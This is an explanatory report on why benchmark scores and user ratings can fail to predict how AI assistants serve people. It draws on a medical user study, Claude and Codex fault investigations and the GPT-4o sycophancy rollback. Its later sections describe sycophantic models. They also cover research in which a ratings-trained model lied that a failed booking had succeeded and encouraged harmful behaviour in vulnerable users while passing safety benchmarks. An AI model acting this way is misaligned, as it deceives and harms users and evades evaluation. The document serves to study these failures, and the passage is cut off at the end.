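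### Medical advice from models and people

An accurate model may not help if its users leave out important facts or misunderstand its answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant received one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

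The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with a language model simulating the patient.

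| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a model chose the right action about as often as the control group, but they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs.

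The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with users, far less often than when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began by giving only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, users often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the conditions users chose were not much more likely to be correct.

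Some of the gap between people and models may come from the scoring. A longer list is more likely to include at least one relevant condition, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But the control group was scored the same way and still did better than the people who used a model.

The models' benchmark scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

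The simulated patients did better than real people and behaved more uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never. How often they chose the right action was only weakly related to how often real people did, and there was no clear relationship for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they are a reason for caution about tests such as τ-Banking and AgentWorld, which also use language models to simulate customers.

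The participants were not ill, and the experiment used models from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions or explain their answers more clearly, so the percentages should not be applied to current assistants. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results for users. They also cite earlier studies in which radiologists using AI, and physicians using language models, did worse than the AI alone, so medical training does not necessarily solve the problem.

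The bank could run a smaller version of this experiment before a major release. It could give 200 people a written problem about an overdraft, let half use the assistant and half use the bank's website, and ask everyone when they need to deposit the money. The answers would show whether people can get the right deadline from the assistant, which testing the assistant alone would not show.

### Why a better score may not help

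These cases point to five causes that the bank can check for:

| Cause | How it might happen at the bank | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The assistant answers more questions correctly, but most repeat contacts are about slow payments | Estimate how many repeat contacts come from wrong answers |
| Wrong proxy | The test rewards complete, polite answers, but customers need the right deadline | See whether high-scoring conversations lead to fewer repeat contacts |
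| Different inputs | Test questions name the card and the fee, while customers ask "why did you charge me?" | Score a recent random sample of real questions |
| User behaviour | The right deadline appears in the fourth paragraph, and customers miss it | Ask people what they would do after reading the answer |
| Over-optimisation | The team tries dozens of prompts and keeps the one with the highest score | Score the winner again on new questions |

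Over-optimisation can happen even if nobody trains a model on the test. Suppose the bank tries 50 prompts that are all equally good, each with an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. On a test with 200 questions, scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 50 will score about 86% on average. The bank would see an apparent gain of about six points, but the winning prompt would score about 80% on new questions.

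A test of the model can also miss the effects of changes in the software around it. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a Microsoft system that suggests code as programmers type. Preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing, without changing the model, cut dismissals per user by 22.4%. In a separate comparison, dismissals fell by 10.1% with a new model and accompanying software changes, but this result was not statistically significant after the team corrected for testing many measures.

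A system could reduce dismissals by showing fewer suggestions, so fewer dismissals are not always an improvement. In the comparison with the new model, the estimated changes in how much suggested code users accepted and kept were slightly negative, though not statistically significant. A team that looked only at dismissals would have missed this possible decline.

### When scores are a good guide

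A score is more likely to predict results when what it measures closely matches the outcome, as with Amazon's best measures, and when the test inputs are recent and come from real use. It also helps if users have little left to do after the system responds. A shopper can buy a product directly from a list of results, but a patient has to describe the symptoms, understand the advice and decide whether to follow it.

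Large differences between versions are easier to predict than small ones. Li and colleagues found this for capability tiers, and OpenAI's replay experiment had its clearest advantage when rates of misbehaviour changed substantially. A big fall in the bank's test score is therefore a good reason to stop a release, but a one-point rise is weak evidence of what customers will experience.

How well a benchmark score predicts results also depends on which outcome the operator chooses. The bank's score might predict how many chats end without a human agent stepping in, but not how many customers get the right refund. The bank needs to check the score separately against each outcome it cares about.

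### Measuring the link on past releases

The bank can use its own records to estimate how well its test score predicts repeat contacts:

1. List every change that went through both the offline test and an A/B test, including changes that the bank rejected.
2. Score the old and new versions again with the same test, leaving out questions that the team used to tune either version.
3. Record the change in the score and the change in repeat contacts, with a margin of error for each.
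4. Plot the changes against each other, calculate their correlation, and count how often the score picked the better version.
5. Write down predictions for the next few releases before their A/B tests begin.

A correlation from a few releases has a wide confidence interval. The usual way to calculate the interval is to convert the correlation, r, to another scale:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

On that scale, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of releases. Suppose the bank finds a correlation of 0.6 across eight releases, after reversing the sign of repeat contacts so that a fall counts as a gain. Then z is 0.69 and the margin is 0.88, giving a range of −0.18 to 1.57. Converted back to correlations, this is −0.18 to 0.92. More releases narrow the interval slowly:

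| Releases | 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.18 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

With data from only eight releases, the bank can't tell whether its score predicts results very well or hardly at all. At one release a month, it would need more than four years to collect data from 50 releases, and by then its customers and its assistant would have changed. It can collect evidence faster by comparing several versions in each A/B test, but comparisons that share a control group are not independent, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten separate releases.

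Counting correct predictions is simpler, but the count needs a baseline. If seven of the bank's eight releases improved results and the score predicted an improvement every time, it would be right seven times out of eight, but so would someone who always predicted success. The score beats this baseline only if it also identifies the release that failed, so the bank needs some failures in its records to test it.

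Noise in the A/B tests makes a score look less predictive than it is. If half of the variation in the measured changes in repeat contacts comes from chance, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.57 (0.8 × √0.5). Larger tests reduce the noise, and the bank can estimate it from the margins of error or from A/A tests.

Selection has a similar effect, because teams usually run A/B tests only on versions that did well offline. If the correlation is 0.6 across all candidates and the scores follow a bell curve, testing only the top fifth would lower it to about 0.33. This may have weakened the link at Booking.com too. The bank could correct for this by occasionally A/B testing a version with a mediocre score, if reviewers have found no serious errors in its answers. OTTO's approach of giving several groups versions with deliberately different scores would provide the same kind of evidence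 in a single experiment.

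## Faults that users noticed and tests missed

Comparing test scores with past results helps the bank only with changes it decided to test. Answers can also get worse because of a change that nobody expected to affect them, such as a new way of distributing requests among servers. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of several investigations that began with users' complaints, when the companies' own tests had shown little or nothing wrong.

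### Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and it found three separate faults:

| Fault | Models | Start | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
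| Some requests went to servers configured for much longer conversations | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | September 4, reaching all of Anthropic's own platforms by September 16 |
| A wrong server setting produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | September 2 |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most likely next word from the model's choices | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

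The routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29 a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and user reports seemed to contradict each other.

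Users' reports also helped engineers see how far the compiler bug had spread. They first found it in Haiku 3.5. After rolling back the change there, they noticed complaints about Opus 3 that matched the bug, and rolled back the change for that model too. They never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

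Anthropic gives several reasons why it was slow to detect the faults. It relied too heavily on noisy evaluations that missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so together they looked like random decline. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers had no clear way to link them to recent changes and didn't immediately suspect the load balancing.

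That jump is good evidence that the complaints reflected a real fault, because it came on the day the share of affected requests began to climb. The reports from early August are weaker evidence. Few requests were affected then, so some of those users may have had bad answers unrelated to the fault.

### Why an average score hides a partial fault

Anthropic doesn't say how much less accurate the misrouted answers were. Assume, purely for illustration, that a fault costs 30 percentage points of accuracy on the requests it affects, taking them from 80% to 50%. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the average falls by 0.008 × 30, or 0.24 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs roughly this many items for each version:

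items per version ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the normal accuracy (0.80) and d is the fall in the average, written as a fraction. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| Share of test items affected | Fall in average accuracy | Items needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.24 points | About 436,000 |
| 16% | 4.8 points | About 1,100 |
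| 100% | 30 points | Fewer than 40 |

Detecting a fault that affects one-twentieth as many requests takes 400 times as many test items, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the share of requests affected. If Claude recovered from most of its mistakes, so that the loss on affected requests was only 10 points, detecting the fault that affected 0.8% of requests would take nearly four million items.

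Asking both versions the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, but not by enough. Even if only 10% of the answers changed between right and wrong from one run to the next, the test would still need about 136,000 questions.

The last row of the table shows that testing each type of server separately needs far fewer questions. A few dozen questions sent only to the wrong servers would have revealed a 30-point loss that was barely detectable in the average, even with hundreds of thousands of questions.

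These figures assume that the test runs on the production system. If it runs on separate servers, the fault affects none of the test items, so adding more will not reveal it. Test results also depend on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes results for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzle games. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other enabled compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. A test that leaves out settings like these measures a different system from the one customers use.

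When a fault is concentrated in certain conversations, the affected users can notice it more easily than someone watching an average score. Under the same assumption, a user who asks 20 questions would normally get about four wrong answers. If sticky routing sends the whole conversation to a faulty server, they would get about ten and easily notice the difference.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

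The next wave of complaints had its source in the software that runs on top of Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traces the complaints to three changes:

1. On March 4 the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
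2. On March 26 it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so that they would resume faster. Engineers intended to delete it once per session, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. They fixed this on April 10.
3. On April 16 it told the model to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and the text between tool calls to 25. It removed the instruction on April 20.

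The last fix came 47 days after the first change, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes six weeks of complaints. Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so the combined effect again looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. None of the changes affected the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model, so a test run through that interface would have passed.

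For the first of the three problems, Anthropic's tests had found that medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, and the company accepted the tradeoff. Users then told it that they preferred the more capable setting. InfoQ writes that Anthropic's tests and its staff's own use caught none of the three problems, which isn't quite right about this one. The tests measured the loss in capability, but they couldn't measure how much it mattered to users.

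Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the effort setting easier to change, but most users stayed on medium. An analyst looking only at this behaviour could have wrongly concluded that people were happy with the new default.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and a short test is unlikely to include an idle period. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The company also believes the bug explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly, because the program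 could no longer reuse stored work from earlier turns.

The length instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of the tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means three percentage points from a base of 80%, the formula above gives about 2,800 items per version as the sample needed to detect it. A test with 500 items would detect it only about 22% of the time.

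Anthropic doesn't report the size of that test or its margin of error, and a team that tries many lines on many tests will find some drops by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared for two models. Removing the instruction was sensible anyway, since a shorter answer is of little use if the code is worse.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, tried to measure the decline independently by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that she found Claude had begun to read fewer files before editing, make more mistakes and need more correction. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread some of the data because Anthropic had stopped showing users the model's full reasoning. That objection applies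 to her estimates of how deeply the model was thinking, but much less to a count of the files it read.

InfoQ considers Laurenzo's symptoms a close match for the three causes, but the dates match only partly, because the shift she described began in late February, before the first of the three changes. Earlier that month, Claude Code had gained a new model and a new way of deciding how much to reason, so one of those may have contributed. Her records also come from heavy engineering use and may not represent what most users experienced.

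Users were better at noticing the decline than at explaining it. Nolan reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was deliberately making Claude worse because it was short of computing capacity, which the company denied. The suspicion had some basis, since the lower effort setting did reduce computation per task, but that suspicion would not have helped anyone find the deletion bug.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

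Complaints can also grow when no single large fault is causing them. In autumn 2025, more and more people said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had got worse around the launch of a new model on September 15. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed an obvious problem. OpenAI still assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time.

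OpenAI first improved the feedback command so that users could mark a report as a bug, a good result, a bad result or something else, and add a comment. Engineers could trace a reported conversation through the system to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI also moved all its staff to the same set-up as outside users and removed more than 60 switches that turned features on or off, which left fewer possible causes to check.

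A separate group spent Monday to Friday proposing explanations and testing them one at a time. It trained models to find how hourly user retention varied with Codex version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription type. Retention can vary for reasons unrelated to quality, because people who work at night or pay for a different plan may have different habits. The group therefore also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Both methods pointed to slight problems with some older machines, and OpenAI stopped using them.

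Tibo describes several other findings:

- More sessions were using compaction, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose.
- A bug in how the system chose words made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.
- When Codex failed to apply an edit, it sometimes deleted the file and tried to create it again, which could cause trouble if something interrupted it.
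- Users complained of long waits although measured response times had improved. In a few reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits.

The team also ruled out some possible causes. Tests of web search and of the past two months' prompt changes showed no decline. A change that added two line breaks to each request did not affect performance. Meanwhile, users had been connecting more tools to Codex, which made their setups more complicated.

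OpenAI found no single large fault that explained a steady decline, only changes in behaviour over time and a collection of smaller problems. Users could still have been right about the decline, because a rise in long sessions could make the average experience worse even if every version performed as well as the last on a short test.

### The Codex fault that a user traced

On January 8, 2026, a user reported a separate fault that the October inquiry had missed. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traces it to a security measure that OpenAI had added on September 30 and released the next day. The measure removed certain settings from the user's environment before Codex's main program started. Some programs need those settings to find the fast software libraries they use for calculations. When Codex launched such a program, the program often ran without an error message but used a much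 slower method. In one of Fitch's tests, the fault made a calculation take 11.3 times as long, about 2.71 seconds instead of 0.239 seconds.

OpenAI's own records support the main points. In the note attached to its fix, OpenAI cited Fitch's report and another user's, and linked the problem to the same security measure. It had added the measure as a precaution, not in response to a known threat. In its release notes, OpenAI said the fault had made some work more than ten times slower and thanked Fitch for the investigation. It merged the fix one day after the report and 100 days after the first faulty release.

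The evidence doesn't fully support a later version of the account. In it, Fitch says that OpenAI's specialists investigated "for weeks" and left without finding a root cause, but Tibo describes a group that worked for one week and found several small causes. The fault Fitch describes also can't explain how the complaints began, because they started to rise around September 15, before the faulty release came out on October 1. The fault affected only people with particular set-ups, and it slowed down the programs that Codex ran but didn't change the model.

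The fault may have added to the complaints about waiting. Fitch lists timeouts among its effects. Tibo had noticed sessions with repeated timeouts but attributed them to the model's persistence. Neither account shows that the fault caused those timeouts.

OpenAI's October evaluations covered every release of Codex's command-line program from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty versions, which started with 0.43. The test machines probably didn't depend on the missing settings, so the programs ran normally. Testing every version is therefore not enough if all the tests run on the same kind of computer.

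### Linking complaints to versions, servers and dates

To distinguish a real rise in complaints from the usual level, the bank needs to know what each customer was using. It should store the time and server with every report, and record the versions of the model, prompt and search software separately. It also needs a dated list of all its changes, including routine ones such as load balancing, and the number of conversations on each server and version, so that it can compare complaint rates instead of counts.

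The benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose a service handles a million requests, 20% of its answers are normally wrong, and users give a thumbs-down to 2% of the wrong ones. The few who press the button aren't typical, but this does less harm when the comparison is between servers with similar users. A fault that costs 30 points of accuracy would change the ratings like this:

| Share of requests affected | Thumbs-down from all requests | Thumbs-down from affected requests only |
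|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 4,000 rises to 4,048 | 32 rises to 80 |
| 16% | 4,000 rises to 4,960 | 640 rises to 1,600 |

A total of 4,000 would often vary by chance by up to about 125 in either direction, so nobody would notice an extra 48. On the affected servers, the figure would usually vary by no more than 11, so a rise from 32 to 80 would be obvious. This may be why Anthropic struggled to make sense of the first reports in August 2025 and why the later increase stood out.

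As with a long list of guardrails, checking many groups produces false alarms, about ten for every 200 combinations of server and version at the 5% level. The bank should therefore test an unusual group before concluding that it has a fault. Sending a few dozen questions to that server may be enough to confirm a large one. Specific complaints help engineers choose the questions. An engineer can do little with "It got stupid", but if a user reports Thai characters in an English answer, a program can search for them.

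News coverage can also produce complaints, but these would tend to rise on all versions and servers at about the same time. A change that reaches every user at once, such as a lower default effort, could produce the same pattern. In that case, the start of the rise should match a date in the list of changes, although complaints may arrive late. Nolan's article on the Claude Code backlash appeared on April 14, when none of the three changes was in effect, according to Anthropic's dates.

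Users can report a fault more precisely when the product gives them a number to watch. In June 2026, Codex users noticed that a single message could use up their whole allowance. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the complaints spread on June 25 and that OpenAI confirmed several overlapping faults on June 30, including automatic code reviews that ran too often and tasks that created unnecessary subtasks. The usage statistics were also partly wrong, so some of the consumption users saw had not happened. On June 27, Tibo had suggested that an anti-abuse mechanism might be to blame, which shows why an operator should keep checking after it finds a plausible explanation.

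The bank could make complaints easier to interpret by installing the search update on only half of its servers at first. Suppose 12 customers then complain about being told the wrong overdraft deadline. If the update hadn't caused the errors and both halves handled similar customers, all 12 complaints would come from the updated half only about once in 4,000 times. If all 12 did, the bank would have good reason to inspect the search software that day, even if the test score hadn't changed.

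## Harms that approval and engagement figures concealed

Users reported the faults in Claude and Codex because they disliked the results. A fault that pleases users is harder to find, because ratings and usage can rise while the system does harm. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update with such a fault to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of the update. OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, which uses reward signals to score a model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a change to memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main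 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company then had to decide whether to release the update:

1. Its offline tests, including those of behaviour, gave generally good results.
2. Some of the staff who try out each new model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off.
3. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version.
4. OpenAI chose to launch because of the users' reaction. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day.
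5. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as it had hoped. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The staff testers' unease was the only evidence of a problem, and OpenAI later said it should have paid closer attention to it.

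For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. They report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI says only that it looks at "usage patterns", ratings and side-by-side preferences in such tests.

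The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a test result. In that case, OpenAI had correctly identified the problem before the launch but had no procedure for taking it into account.

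The rollback did not remove the problem either. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. According to the Times, the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If GG was the control in the A/B test, even a perfect comparison would not have revealed the sycophancy that both versions shared. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases can't establish how often such crises happen or how many of them GG caused.

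Within days of the launch, users publicly complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The same behavior had looked like success in thumbs ratings and return rates. This is likely because users rate one answer at a time and a single compliment is pleasant, but they soon notice when every idea gets the same compliment.

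### The missing test for sycophancy

OpenAI's technical tests also failed, because none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, according to the Times.

General tests are a poor substitute. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four different sets of instructions. They then tested its general knowledge, and separately how often it ended with the right answer after a simulated user kept arguing for another one:

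| Instructions | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| None (the model's default) | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Be supportive and disagree gently | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Agree, even at the expense of accuracy | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The four versions look almost identical on the general test. On the test where the customer pushes back, about 60 questions per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap between the first two rows. The bank could write such a test in a day. The simulated customer would ask about the overdraft deadline, get the right answer, then insist that a friend at the same bank had until midnight.

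OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned an opt-in early-testing phase for users and said it would announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

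### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The GPT-4o incident shows that ratings can favour a sycophantic model, but not whether people approve of conversations that are bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such conversations among 1.5 million from the consumer version of Claude, all from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows any of this directly, so they mainly measured the potential for it:

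- **Reality distortion:** Claude confirms a belief that it should question, such as a user's theory that relatives and officials are spying on them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets Claude decide who is right or wrong, and Claude obliges by calling a partner "toxic".
- **Action distortion:** Claude takes over a personal decision, for example by writing a break-up message word for word.

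Disempowerment counted as "actualised" when the conversation contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

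According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for reality distortion, about one in 2,100 for value judgement distortion, and about one in 6,000 for action distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025:

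| Type of conversation | Share of ratings that were thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, all three kinds | Above average |
| The user seemed to have acted on Claude's judgement or message | Well below average |
| The user seemed to have adopted a false belief | Above average |

The rows of the table describe different conversations, not the same people at two times, so they don't show that people changed their minds after acting. The low ratings in the second row are partly a product of the method. The signs that someone had acted often included regret, such as "I should have listened to my intuition", and people who express regret are likely to give poor ratings. The method has the opposite effect in the third row, where it raises the ratings, because one sign of a false belief was that the user thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

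The first row is better evidence because its classifiers flagged risky behaviour rather than signs of pleasure or regret. But people who readily accept what Claude tells them may also rate generously, and the data cannot show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

### When to ask for feedback

People can rate a consequence only after they have experienced it and connected it to the answer. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training with delayed feedback, formally distinguishes immediate ratings, which reflect the outcome the user expects, from ratings given in hindsight, which reflect what happened. The conversation itself may have shaped the user's expectation. The paper argues mathematically that showing evaluators the outcome before they rate generally reduces the mismatch between what a model learns and what people want.

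The bank could measure how much its immediate ratings miss by randomising when it surveys customers. Suppose it asks 4,000 customers whether the assistant told them anything wrong, half on the day of the chat and half after their next statement. If 3% of the first group and 8% of the second say yes, the same-day survey misses more than half of the errors that customers eventually notice. The bank would need to follow up with customers who don't reply. Even the later survey would miss errors that users never discover, such as a wrongly refused refund or the false beliefs that some Claude users kept.

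### Trials of sycophantic answers

Experiments with random assignment can separate the effect of an answer from the kind of person who receives it, which ratings from live traffic can't do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

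On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who talked to the other model, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher, and their stated likelihood of returning was 13% higher. An operator comparing the models on those last two measures would have chosen the sycophantic one, even though it made people less willing to repair the relationship.

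The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism, because the other model disapproved of the user. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral model for comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as mild approval. There is also no settled standard for how much a model should agree with users. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critical letter in *Science*, they accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider.

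*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral model. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model didn't lead people to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral model did. These outcomes differ from those Cheng and colleagues measured, but the result suggests that criticism may account for part of the effect they found.

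In their longer trial, 1,364 people spent three weeks either talking about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or having no AI conversations. After each session, people with the sycophantic model felt more understood and found the conversation more helpful than those with the neutral one, so a survey at the end of each chat would have favoured the sycophantic model. Over the three weeks, however, they reported lower satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with others. The effect is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, so another team should repeat the trial before an operator relies on the result.

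Naveed and Fain tested the opposite case, in which a more accurate assistant loses approval. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version told to put accuracy first scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the default, and people also trusted it less. Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. The pressure test also used different questions from the discussions, so the result doesn't show that people preferred wrong answers.

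Users may not notice sycophancy while it is happening. Stanford University (2026), reporting on experiments by Cheng and colleagues, explains that the models seldom told users outright that they were right. When a user asked about deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, one model replied that the actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of 24 people solving problems with a more or a less sycophantic chatbot, found that most did not notice how sycophancy affected the answers. Some noticed a difference but attributed it to tone, formatting or their own prompts.

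### What models learn from simulated ratings

The sycophantic models in these trials were following instructions to agree. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model would learn from ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model. Other language models played its users and rated its answers, and the team retrained it over several rounds on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

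In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a poor rating if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel. The bank could train the same behaviour into its assistant if customers rate a chat about a disputed payment before they can see whether the assistant filed the dispute.

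In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use. The researchers made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that these users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise them from the details they gave about themselves and to encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the descriptions of gameable users didn't say that they were gullible.

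Standard tests did not detect this targeting. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. A sycophancy test is therefore not enough if it includes no users like those at risk.

The usual remedies also disappointed:

- **Adding safety examples to the training data** did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was.
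- **Removing conversations that an LLM judge considered harmful** worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about success and more often talked users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and they acknowledge that some of the ratings were unrealistic. The models were also small, though larger Gemma 2 models showed the same pattern. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in commercial products, where ratings are usually one reward signal among many.

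### How optimisation widens the gap

The argument that approval can conceal harm rests on four premises:

1. **Users judge an answer by what they know at the time.** This matters less when they can test it on the spot, as with code that either runs or crashes.
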